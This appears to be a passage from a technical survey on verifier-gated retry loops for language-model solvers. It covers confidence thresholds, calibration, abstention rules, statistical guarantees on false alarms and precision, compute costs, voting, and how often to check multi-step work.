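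The same study measured the four rates in other settings. The next table uses them in the accuracy formula to estimate the effect of one gated retry in each setting, with a single verifier vote and the last answer returned. The estimates assume that rejected answers have the same repair and damage rates as answers in general. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | p | a | f | r | d | One gated retry, calculated | Five forced repairs, measured |
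|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct problem text | 74 | 83 | 44 | 42 | 2 | 80 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered text | 70 | 82 | 36 | 32 | 79 | 66 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered text | 80 | 39 | 36 | 5 | 94 | 35 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 80 | 88 | 11 | 2 | 62 | 74 | 15 |

In the first row, repair almost never makes a correct answer wrong, and five rounds work better than one. In the last row, the verifier is much better but the repairer fixes almost nothing, so a retry still lowers accuracy. A good verifier sends fewer correct answers to the repairer, but it doesn't improve the repairs.

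Llama's verifier accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so VRR-Stop also can't estimate the verifier's error rates. VRR-Stop scored only 22.3 percent with Llama, compared with 80.3 percent with no repair. For such cases, the researchers propose VRR-Guard, which replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the old one. VRR-Guard scored 79.3 percent with Llama. In the favourable setting, however, it scored 81.0 percent, below the 87.5 percent from five forced repairs. Like GuardedRepair, it gives up some repairs to avoid most of the damage.

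### Long refinement loops for proofs

Olympiad proofs are the best-known case where many rounds of revision work well. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses one model as both solver and verifier. The solver writes a proof and improves it once. The verifier then lists errors and gaps, an optional review removes mistaken objections, and the solver revises the proof. Verification and revision repeat until the proof passes five checks in a row or the system gives up. The researchers ran the whole procedure several times on each problem.

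With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and chose the best, the scores were between 21 and 38 percent. The comparison didn't control for the amount of computation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

Repair is more useful here than on school arithmetic for three reasons. The first proof is usually wrong, so repair can rarely spoil a correct one. A proof with one gap can keep its other steps, whereas most of the wrong solutions in Hegde's experiment had nothing worth keeping. Gemini also nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, so each later round let it continue unfinished work.

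Requiring five passes in a row makes false rejections more likely, but in this loop a false rejection leads to another round instead of a lost answer. The solver can then clarify a sound step instead of changing it. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed serious errors but sometimes objected to trivial gaps, though they did not measure either rate.

Later systems have kept the long loop, but its benefit varies by model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested a long-running agent loop on the 2026 olympiad, which is scored out of 42 points. GLM 5.2 scored 32.0 points in the loop and 20.7 in its maker's own coding agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.0 points higher in the loop than in its maker's agent. The systems also differed in their tools and running time, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. *Magenta* (2026) adds a formal check in Lean and then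 has another model confirm that the formal proof covers the whole written argument.

A system can also use this much computation without feedback. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a system called Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by writing many solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining the best, without revising any in response to criticism.

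## Where to set the confidence threshold

The accept rates a and f depend on both the verifier and the threshold t. Raising t lowers both rates, because the gate rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The table compares three thresholds for one hypothetical verifier, with the same solver and revision as before (p = 0.70, r = 0.30, d = 0.15).

| Threshold | a | f | Answers retried | First-pass precision | Final accuracy |
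|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.60 | 13% | 79% | 73.4% |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.30 | 28% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| High | 0.70 | 0.10 | 48% | 94% | 75.0% |

The high threshold makes accepted answers the most trustworthy, but it requires 70 percent more retries than the middle threshold and results in slightly lower final accuracy.

The break-even condition explains why accuracy peaks at the middle threshold. With these values of r and d, retrying raises accuracy when more than a third of the answers it replaces are wrong. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one sends back another 146 answers per 1,000, of which 90 (62 percent) are wrong, so accuracy rises. Moving from the middle to the high one sends back another 200, of which only 60 (30 percent) are wrong, so accuracy falls. The effect of a small change in the threshold depends on the error rate among answers that score close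 to t. A developer who checked only the error rate among all rejected answers would miss the loss, because it is still 56 percent at the high threshold.

### Four sources of a score

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the verifier for a percentage. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it tends to be one of a few high values.

The score can instead come from token probabilities. If the verifier must reply "correct" or "incorrect", the score can be the probability it assigns to "correct". In *Once-More*, Gao, Ng and Wang (2026) use the solver's own token probabilities to decide when to call a verifier. Their system computes the perplexity of each sentence or step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They set the threshold on held-out data so that the system checks a chosen share of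 the steps, such as the most uncertain quarter. This fixes the amount of checking in advance, but not the error rate.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that token probabilities are no longer always preferable to stated percentages, though developers used to favor them. On three benchmarks, its method of asking models to state their confidence gave better calibration and a wider spread of scores. Leading models released after 2025 kept their accuracy as judges under this method, while older models lost some. Many commercial services also don't provide token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence as the only cheap option.

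A system can also compute a confidence score by counting repeated verdicts, as VRR-Stop does with eight votes. Eight votes give nine possible scores but take eight times as much computation as one verdict, and all eight can be wrong if they share a blind spot.

Finally, a developer can train a model to output a score, as Cobbe and colleagues did. A process reward model is a trained scorer that rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

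### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers that score 0.80, 80 percent should be right. Suppose a verifier gives 1,000 answers one of three scores:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 150 | 40 | 27% |

This verifier is overconfident at every level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.33, or 0.16.

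Overconfident scores lead to a threshold that is too low. If the scores were accurate, 20 percent of the answers scored 0.80 would be wrong, which is below the break-even share of one third, so the gate should accept them. In fact 40 percent are wrong, so the gate should retry them. Retrying only the lowest-scoring group gives a final accuracy of 72.7 percent, and retrying the two lowest groups raises it to about 73.5 percent.

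A developer with labelled answers can correct miscalibrated confidence scores without changing the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the standard methods. Histogram binning groups the scores and replaces each one with the share of correct answers in its group, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.60 if 60% of the answers in its group are correct. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and temperature scaling adjusts the model's probabilities with a single number.

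None of these methods helps the verifier tell right answers from wrong ones, because they change the scores but leave their order essentially the same. A verifier that gives every answer 0.70 is perfectly calibrated for a solver that is right 70 percent of the time, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to accept. The usual measure of ordering is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

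Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, measured both properties for verifiers that score an agent's work after each step. On competition mathematics, a process reward model had an AUROC of 0.69 and a poor ECE of 0.18. On GSM8K, Claude Haiku 3.5's stated probabilities had a good ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.60. The first verifier is the better starting point for an accept-or-retry check, because a few hundred labelled answers can fix its calibration, while the second verifier's poor ordering has no comparably easy fix.

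### Confidence in current models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers who use models as judges commonly assume, without checking, that the models' confidence is calibrated. Recent measurements don't support that assumption. Most of them concern a model's confidence in its own answers, so they are only a rough guide to how it would score another model's answers.

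*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

GPT-5.6-sol's scores were also bunched near the top. With buried evidence, 118 of its 123 answers had a confidence of 90 or more, and 22 of those were wrong. A gate with t = 0.90 would have sent back five answers, four of them wrong. Its true-accept rate would have been 99 percent and its false-accept rate 85 percent, which is close to having no gate. With clean evidence, all 123 answers were in the top band, so the gate would have rejected nothing. Recalibration can't help much here, because right and wrong answers have nearly the same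 score.

Scores for written quality can fail in the same way. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 53 open-ended engineering problems and rated each solution from 0 to 10 on four aspects of its modelling and reasoning. Experts, helped by numerical checks, separately judged whether each solution was feasible, meaning it respected the data and every mandatory constraint. One earlier system, MM-Agent running on DeepSeek-V3, averaged 8.1 although only 3 of its 53 solutions were feasible. Those three averaged 8.3, so no threshold on such a score could separate them from the rest.

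Results from other tests are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 leading models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than random guessing with appropriately low confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

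On tasks that ask a model to fill gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. An accept-or-retry check depends mostly on calibration at the top of the confidence scale, where GPT-5.2's error was under 0.01 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.05. For the other models, accepting an answer because the model reported its highest confidence would have been unsafe.

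Research problems are harder still to judge. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with its success on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, using Lean to verify the proofs. Confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.71, which is enough to decide which problems to try first but weak for a gate.

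Models can also be overconfident in long conversations. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 95 percent confident in its answers to technical questions after five turns, but only about 80 percent were right.

Training can change this behaviour. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model's stated confidence and moved most of its errors from high to low confidence without reducing its accuracy. The rate of confident errors, by the study's strict measure, fell more than tenfold. Internal measurements suggested that training mainly taught the model to report a signal it already had. This kind of training helps a gate more than recalibration does, because it separates the confidence scores of right and wrong answers.

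### The acceptance rule

If the score is calibrated, the best threshold can be calculated from r, d and the cost of a retry. Let c be the probability that the current answer is correct, and let k be the cost of a retry divided by the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a retry costs five cents, k is 0.05.

Accepting the answer is worth c. Retrying and returning the result is worth:

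- c(1 − d) + (1 − c)r − k

The first term covers correct answers that survive the retry, and the second covers wrong answers that it repairs. Accepting is at least as good when c ≥ c(1 − d) + (1 − c)r − k, which simplifies to:

- c ≥ (r − k) / (r + d)

With r = 0.30, d = 0.15 and k = 0, the gate should accept any answer that is at least 67 percent likely to be correct. This threshold matches the break-even share of one wrong answer in three, and VRR-Stop uses it with k = 0. At k = 0.05, the threshold drops to 56 percent. If k is as large as r, the system should never retry.

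For an independent fresh attempt, r = p and d = 1 − p, so the threshold becomes p − k. The system should keep an answer unless a new one's chance of being right is higher by more than k. Here p should be the solver's chance of success on that particular problem. If the solver succeeds 30 percent of the time on a hard problem, the system should keep an answer with a 40 percent chance of being correct, even if the solver's average is 70 percent.

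The rule assumes that r and d are the same at every score, which is doubtful because low scores are more common on hard problems, where a retry is less likely to repair a wrong answer and may be more likely to damage a correct one. Suppose that among low-scoring answers r is 0.05 and d is 0.50. The threshold for those answers is then 9 percent, so the gate should accept an answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct. A gate that used the overall rates would send it back. Developers can check for this by measuring r and d separately for low, medium and high scores.

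The threshold also depends on the fallback rule. The derivation assumes that the system always returns the retry's answer. If the system instead keeps the first answer unless the second passes the gate, ra and df replace r and d, so the threshold for a free retry is ra / (ra + df). With a = 0.90 and f = 0.30, it rises from 67 to 86 percent.

### When the system may abstain

A system that can leave a question blank needs to know how bad a wrong answer is. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −w. Answering is worth c − w(1 − c), so the system should answer when:

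- c ≥ w / (1 + w)

This is a form of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for character-recognition machines in 1957. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, as in many examinations, the system should always answer. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, the threshold is 50 percent, and if the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75 percent.

With w = 3, r = 0.30 and d = 0.15, the two rules together imply that an unchecked revision is never worth making, so the system should either accept or abstain. For an answer below the 67 percent break-even point, revision raises the chance of being correct, but that chance stays below 67 percent, and the system needs 75 percent to return the answer. For an answer above the break-even point, revision lowers the chance of being correct.

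Checking the retry too makes it useful again. Suppose the retry is a fresh attempt by the 70 percent solver, checked at the middle threshold. It yields an accepted correct answer 63 percent of the time and an accepted wrong one 9 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.63 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.36. The first answer is worth 4c − 3, which exceeds 0.36 only when c is above 84 percent. The first check should therefore be stricter than the last one, where 75 percent is enough because the only alternative is a blank.

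### Limiting how much correct work the gate rejects

These rules need a calibrated score and good estimates of several rates. Sadhuka and colleagues instead use labelled examples to set a threshold that caps the share of correct work the gate rejects (1 − a, which they call the false alarm rate). Their method, E-valuator, is for multi-step agents, where a verifier scores the run after each step and the gate can stop it at any point. Each check adds another chance of stopping a good run. If a successful run has an independent 5 percent chance of a low score at each of ten steps, the gate stops about 40 percent of successful runs.

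Calibration doesn't solve this problem, even with one check per run. Suppose that out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. Then 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second are successful. A developer who wants to lose at most 1 percent of successful runs might reject every run that scores 0.01 or less. That rejects 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. A threshold on a calibrated score limits the chance that any one rejected run is successful, but when nearly all runs score low, the threshold can still reject many of the successful runs.

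E-valuator works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred runs with known outcomes and split them in half.
2. With the first half, fit a simple classifier for each step. It estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one.
3. For each successful run in the second half, record the highest value that this ratio ever reached.
4. Set the threshold so that at most the allowed share of successful runs should exceed it, with a margin for the size of the sample. Stop any new run whose ratio goes over the threshold.

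Because the third step uses the highest ratio in the run, the limit applies to the run as a whole. With the study's settings, the fourth step needs at least 49 successful runs in the second half for a 10 percent limit, and 116 for a 5 percent limit. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linked facts, with the limit on false alarms at 40 percent.

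| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, stop below 0.40 | 60% | 84% |
| Ratio, with a threshold from theory | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, with the threshold from step 4 | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets in the study. But the table also shows that a guarantee can do little for a weak verifier. Claude Haiku 3.5's AUROC on these runs was only 0.65, and the gate had to stop nearly a third of the successful runs to stop 78 percent of the failing ones. The guarantee also does not limit f. Someone more worried about wrong answers could swap the roles of successful and failing runs to cap the share of failing runs that get through.

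### Limiting the share of accepted answers that are wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim for precision instead in *CP-AGENT*. Their system writes programs for programming contests, and hidden tests determine whether each program is correct. For each candidate threshold, the method counts how many programs in a calibration set were accepted and how many of those were wrong, then computes an upper confidence limit on the true share of accepted programs that are wrong. The gate uses the most lenient threshold whose limit is within the allowed error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the gate accepts nothing.

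The proof is sound if new problems resemble the calibration problems, but it requires a lot of data. The study allowed 10 percent wrong acceptances at each attempt and divided its error allowance among five attempts and five versions of the system. Under those settings, a threshold needs at least 66 accepted programs at an attempt to qualify, even if all of them are correct, and the calibration set had 166 problems.

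In practice, the method had only one threshold to choose from, because CP-Agent's gate accepts a program when it passes all its tests. The experiments therefore audit a fixed gate and don't show how well the method picks a threshold. CP-Agent writes some of the tests itself. It generates up to 32 inputs for a problem, runs 16 slow but simple programs to compute the outputs, and keeps a test when at least nine programs agree on the output.

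Wang and colleagues examined 117 programs that had passed the public tests. The added tests accepted 47 of the 66 correct programs (a = 0.71) and 11 of the 51 wrong ones (f = 0.22). Precision rose substantially, from 56 to 81 percent, but 19 percent of the accepted programs were still wrong. That is almost twice the budget, so a gate with this record would not qualify under the study's own rule.

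The study also calculates a lower bound on the chance that the system solves a problem within five attempts before accepting any wrong program. The bound is 3.6 percent for the plain model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, and 25.4 percent for the full system. On a separate contest benchmark, the full system solved 33.9 percent of problems within five attempts. Such bounds are better for comparing designs than for predicting results.

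### Choosing a threshold by experiment

The most direct method is to try several thresholds and count the successes. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-VERIFIER* for agents that repair software. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is below t, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best of three. Raising t makes the agent propose alternatives more often, much as a higher threshold causes more retries in the accept-or-retry loop, but here the choice comes before the action takes effect.

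The threshold study used MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent on 202 tasks. These are the results for a version of the small model that had learned to score actions from labels written by GPT-5.6:

| Threshold | Actions reconsidered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 68.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 72.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 72.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.7% | 72.0% |
| 1 (every action) | 100% | 67.2% |

Results from repeated runs varied by two to four points, so the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3 are indistinguishable, and even the gain over no verifier is uncertain. The drop when the agent reconsiders every action is more informative. Most actions are already fine, so overruling them is more likely to hurt than help. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model learned from very different alternatives, whereas the agent's own three proposals are often nearly the same and harder to rank.

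Choosing the right steps to check also mattered more than checking often. In an earlier test with MiniMax-M2.7 as its own verifier, reconsidering every fifth step left the success rate half a point below the baseline. Reconsidering only the final steps, about 4 percent of the total, raised it by 1.1 points.

On the full set of 500 tasks, the best version of the system raised MiniMax-M2.7's success rate from 75.5 to 77.2 percent and added 9 percent to the cost. This result slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same agent on 202 of those tasks.

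### Reusing a threshold with another model

Zou and colleagues ran a fairer test on another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using t = 0.2 throughout without tuning it. The best version still raised the agent's success rate, from 72.6 to 74.3 percent, but the version in the table above raised it by only 0.6 points. That version had done best at t = 0.1 with MiniMax-M2.7, although the differences between thresholds there were within the noise.

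A cutoff that suits one solver can be wrong for another. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff for a free revision at the score that means a 67 percent chance of being correct, then replaces a solver that is right 70 percent of the time with one that is right 90 percent of the time. If the verifier scores right and wrong answers just as before, the same score now means an 89 percent chance, and the old cutoff sends back answers that the gate should keep. If the retry is instead a free, independent fresh attempt, the cutoff score set for the old solver remains right, because the break-even probability rises with the solver's accuracy.

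The verifier's scores will probably change too, because a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch. Changing the task can be as disruptive as changing the model. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies of model judges had not tested whether a recalibration fitted on one task works on another. A developer who changes the solver, the verifier or the type of problem should therefore label a new sample and set the threshold again.

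### Thresholds that loosen after repeated rejections

Some systems change the threshold while they run. EngiAgent, the engineering system by Zhou and colleagues, has a verifier that compares a generated model with the original problem. The verifier is instructed to relax its standards after more than five rejections in a row, and to reject only fundamental errors after more than eight. This is meant to stop endless loops, and there is a good case for it, because a verifier that misreads a problem can keep rejecting sound answers.

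But a long run of rejections can also mean that the solver can't solve the problem, and a lenient gate does the most harm in that case. Suppose every attempt is wrong and a strict gate accepts 10 percent of wrong answers. The chance that it accepts one within eight attempts is 57 percent. If the gate loosens after the sixth rejection and accepts 60 percent of wrong answers on the last two attempts, the chance is 91 percent.

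Across three models, EngiAgent produced 105 numerical solutions, of which 101 were feasible. Other safeguards may explain this high rate, since the system also has to run each model successfully and a separate evaluator reviews the result. The study's ablations, which removed parts of the system one at a time, did not include the loosening rule, so its effect is unknown. Returning to the planner or abstaining would also end the loop, without requiring the gate to accept an answer it has just rejected.

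## What checking costs, and how often to check

A gate adds to the cost of every problem, including those the solver gets right at once. The cost is easiest to count in solver calls. The **verifier price** v is the cost of one verifier call divided by the cost of one solver call. If the gate accepts a share s of first answers, and the system returns the second answer unchecked, the average cost of a problem is:

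- cost = 1 + v + (1 − s), where s = pa + (1 − p)f

In the standard example (p = 0.70, a = 0.90, f = 0.30), the verifier accepts the first attempt with probability s = 0.72, so the system makes an average of 1.28 solver calls and one verifier call. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* measured v = 0.874 for a yes-or-no check by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which brings the total cost to that of about 2.15 solver calls. Adding a planner that costs 0.3 of a solver call once and a hypothesis stage that costs 0.2 on each attempt would raise the total to about 2.7.

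Checking the second answer as well, which helps only if the fallback rule uses its score, raises 2.15 to 2.40.

With an independent retry, the gate raises accuracy from 70 to 82.6 percent, and each additional correct answer takes about as much compute as nine solver calls. With the revision from the earlier examples, accuracy reaches only 75.3 percent, and each additional correct answer takes as much compute as 22 solver calls. The verifier accounts for three quarters of the added compute because it runs on every problem, while the retry runs on 28 percent of them.

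### Cheap and expensive verifiers

The compute needed for verification varies enormously. Running a program test takes almost no compute compared with a model call. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns written problems into mathematical optimization models. The system's two checks use about 300 to 660 tokens each, far fewer than the modelling and coding steps. They also run before the coding step, so catching an error at that point saves work later.

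Proofs are at the other extreme. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares methods for checking solutions to Putnam competition problems, each using about 128,000 tokens per solution and allowed to reject at most 5 percent of correct solutions. Repeatedly judging the whole solution caught 41.4 percent of the wrong ones. Dividing the solution into parts, proposing possible errors and then testing each proposal caught 86.2 percent. Using a model trained for the testing step raised that to 94.8 percent.

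Even a check that takes little compute is wasted if no budget remains for a second attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a coding agent that resolved 32.5 percent of software issues with one attempt each. Discarding the attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method selected no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

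### Three votes or one check

The same money could buy more attempts and a majority vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that voting often cost less than a tenth as much as automated multi-agent designs, so it is a serious alternative. If three attempts are independent and all wrong answers are the same, the vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 78.4 percent in the standard example. The vote is therefore less accurate than the gate with an independent retry, and it uses three calls instead of 2.15.

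Voting does better when wrong answers differ from each other, because one correct answer can then tie with two wrong ones instead of being outvoted. The next table also covers the earlier mix of easy and hard problems (95 and 45 percent solved).

| Method | Cost | Equally hard problems | Easy and hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Gate and one independent retry | 2.15 | 82.6% | 78.9% |
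| Three votes, wrong answers all the same | 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| Three votes, wrong answers all different, ties broken at random | 3 | 84.7% | 77.8% |

A system can skip the third attempt when the first two agree. Voting then takes an average of about 2.4 or 2.5 calls, still a little more than the gate.

Both methods help less when easy and hard problems are mixed, and voting can lose almost all of its benefit. On the hard half, where a wrong answer is the most common one, voting lowers accuracy from 45 to 42.5 percent. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 61 percent. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B helped little because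 it struggled with mostly the same ones.

Verifiers share their mistakes too. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call therefore changed accuracy on MATH-500 by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the extra calls added 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts.

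This dependence also undermines some theoretical comparisons. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a solver that is right 55 percent of the time and a verifier with a = 0.80 and f = 0.20. Voting would need about 1,400 attempts to reduce errors to one in a thousand, while repeated checking and retrying would need a few dozen calls. Both counts assume that attempts and checks are independent, an assumption that Iyengar's measurements contradict.

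The verifier's advantage over voting is on problems where the correct answer is in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Choosing answers with the verifier instead of a vote cut selection errors from 24.7 to 3.1 percent. On GSM8K the two methods were about equal overall, but when most attempts were already right, the vote chose correctly 99.7 percent of the time and the verifier 92.7 percent.

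A developer can use a small labelled pilot to decide how to divide compute between attempts and checks. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies and how the verifier errs, then sets the numbers of attempts and checks. Across several benchmarks, its settings came within 0.8 points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

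### Checking only when the votes disagree

Voting and checking can also work together. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer each problem four times. If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer. If not, it made one extra call to compare the different answers, without showing how many votes each had. The table gives accuracy in percent. JEEBench comes from India's engineering entrance examination.

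| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Solver checks its own answers, on a structured form | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, on the same form | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, without the form | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible choice among the four | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Checking with the larger model, without the form, increased token use by 21, 49 and 69 percent on the three benchmarks. These percentages count a gpt-oss-120b token the same as one from a solver with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentage increase in price could be different.

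Self-checking lowered accuracy because the votes were stronger evidence than the checks. On a development sample from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time. Choosing the one-vote answer over the majority makes sense only if the verifier's ratio a/f exceeds about 32. The solvers' ratio was 1.6 when they checked themselves, and gpt-oss-120b's was 47.5.

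Skipping the check when answers are unanimous saves less checking on hard problems and lets more errors through. The system skipped the check on 74 percent of GSM8K problems but only 10 percent of JEEBench problems, and 46 percent of the unanimous JEEBench answers were wrong.

Using gpt-oss-120b as the solver might have been a better use of the money, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that a verifier that did not help when it judged another model's answers was more accurate when it answered the questions itself. It was also cheaper, because it no longer had to read the other model's answers.

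### Average and worst-case delay

The gate's average of 2.15 calls is a poor guide to how long a user waits. Suppose a solver call takes 20 seconds and a check takes 0.874 times as long. Then 72 percent of problems finish in about 37 seconds and the other 28 percent take about 57. If the gate also checks the second answer, the longest wait is about 75 seconds. Three voters can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. Voting uses more calls than the gate here but takes about half as long or less.

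Hard problems cause most of the long waits. With the same mix of easy and hard problems as before, the gate sends back 13 percent of answers on the easy half and 43 percent on the hard half.

Stopping at the first accepted attempt can save computation, but a system gets the full saving only if it waits for each verdict before starting the next attempt. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping early used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget with about the same success rate.

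In tasks with several steps, a system can avoid some of the delay from checking. *Sherlock* (2025) starts the next steps while the verifier is still running. If verification changes the earlier result substantially, the system discards the affected steps and reruns them. This suits pipelines in which most checks change little, because each rollback wastes the work done in the meantime.

### Errors that add up over steps

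Small error rates compound when every step depends on the last. If each of ten steps is right 95 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Suppose a check after each step catches half the errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry, which repairs 60 percent of the errors caught. Accuracy per step then rises to 96.5 percent, and the task succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

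False rejections can cancel the gain from the gate. Suppose the gate also rejects 10 percent of correct steps, which means it sends back nearly four correct results for every wrong one. If retrying turns 15 percent of those correct steps into errors, accuracy per step falls to 95.1 percent and the task again succeeds 60 percent of the time. At v = 0.874, the gate also raises the total compute from 10 solver calls to the equivalent of about 20.

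When Zou and colleagues checked every step of a coding agent, the cost more than doubled and the share of solved tasks rose only from 75.5 percent to about 76.

### Retrying until the gate accepts

On a long task, a system may need to retry a step until the gate accepts it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* derives the cost for a verifier that makes mistakes. Each attempt costs 1 + v, and the gate accepts it with probability s, so a step needs 1/s attempts on average:

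- cost per accepted step = (1 + v) / s

To make acceptance more reliable, the gate can require t consecutive checks to pass. If the checks err independently, aᵗ and fᵗ replace a and f here and in the formula for precision, and tv replaces v. The table gives the results for the standard example.

| Checks required | Accepted answers that are correct | Attempts | Cost | Cost if checking stops at the first rejection |
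|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 1.39 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 1.68 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 1.93 | 6.99 | 5.83 |

As with voting, shared mistakes would make the real precision lower.

False rejections make the number of solver calls grow faster than the length of the task. To keep the same overall chance of success, a longer task needs a lower error rate per step. Each step therefore needs more checks, and each extra check rejects some correct answers. With this verifier, which accepts 90 percent of correct answers, a task ten times as long requires about 12 times as many solver calls. If the verifier accepted only 60 percent, it would require about 55 times as many.

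### How many steps between checks

A system can also let several steps pass before it checks. Suppose a perfect verifier checks the result after every k steps, and a rejection sends the system back to the last accepted checkpoint. If the solver errs on a share ε of steps, all k steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so each segment needs (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + v, and a task of n steps contains n/k segments:

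- cost = (n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Frequent checks spend too much on the verifier. Rare ones waste solver calls, because a single error discards the whole segment. When ε is small and the verifier is not too expensive, the cheapest interval is approximately:

- k ≈ √(v/ε)

With v = 0.874 and ε = 0.05, this gives 4.2 steps, and the exact formula gives 3.7. Engineers have long used a similar square-root rule to decide how often a computer should save its work.

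The table shows the average number of solver calls needed to complete a ten-step task. Every option ends with ten correct steps, because the check is perfect.

| Steps between checks | 5% error per step | 1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 12.0 |

In both columns, checking every step costs more than any other option, including running the whole task, checking the final result and starting again after a failure.

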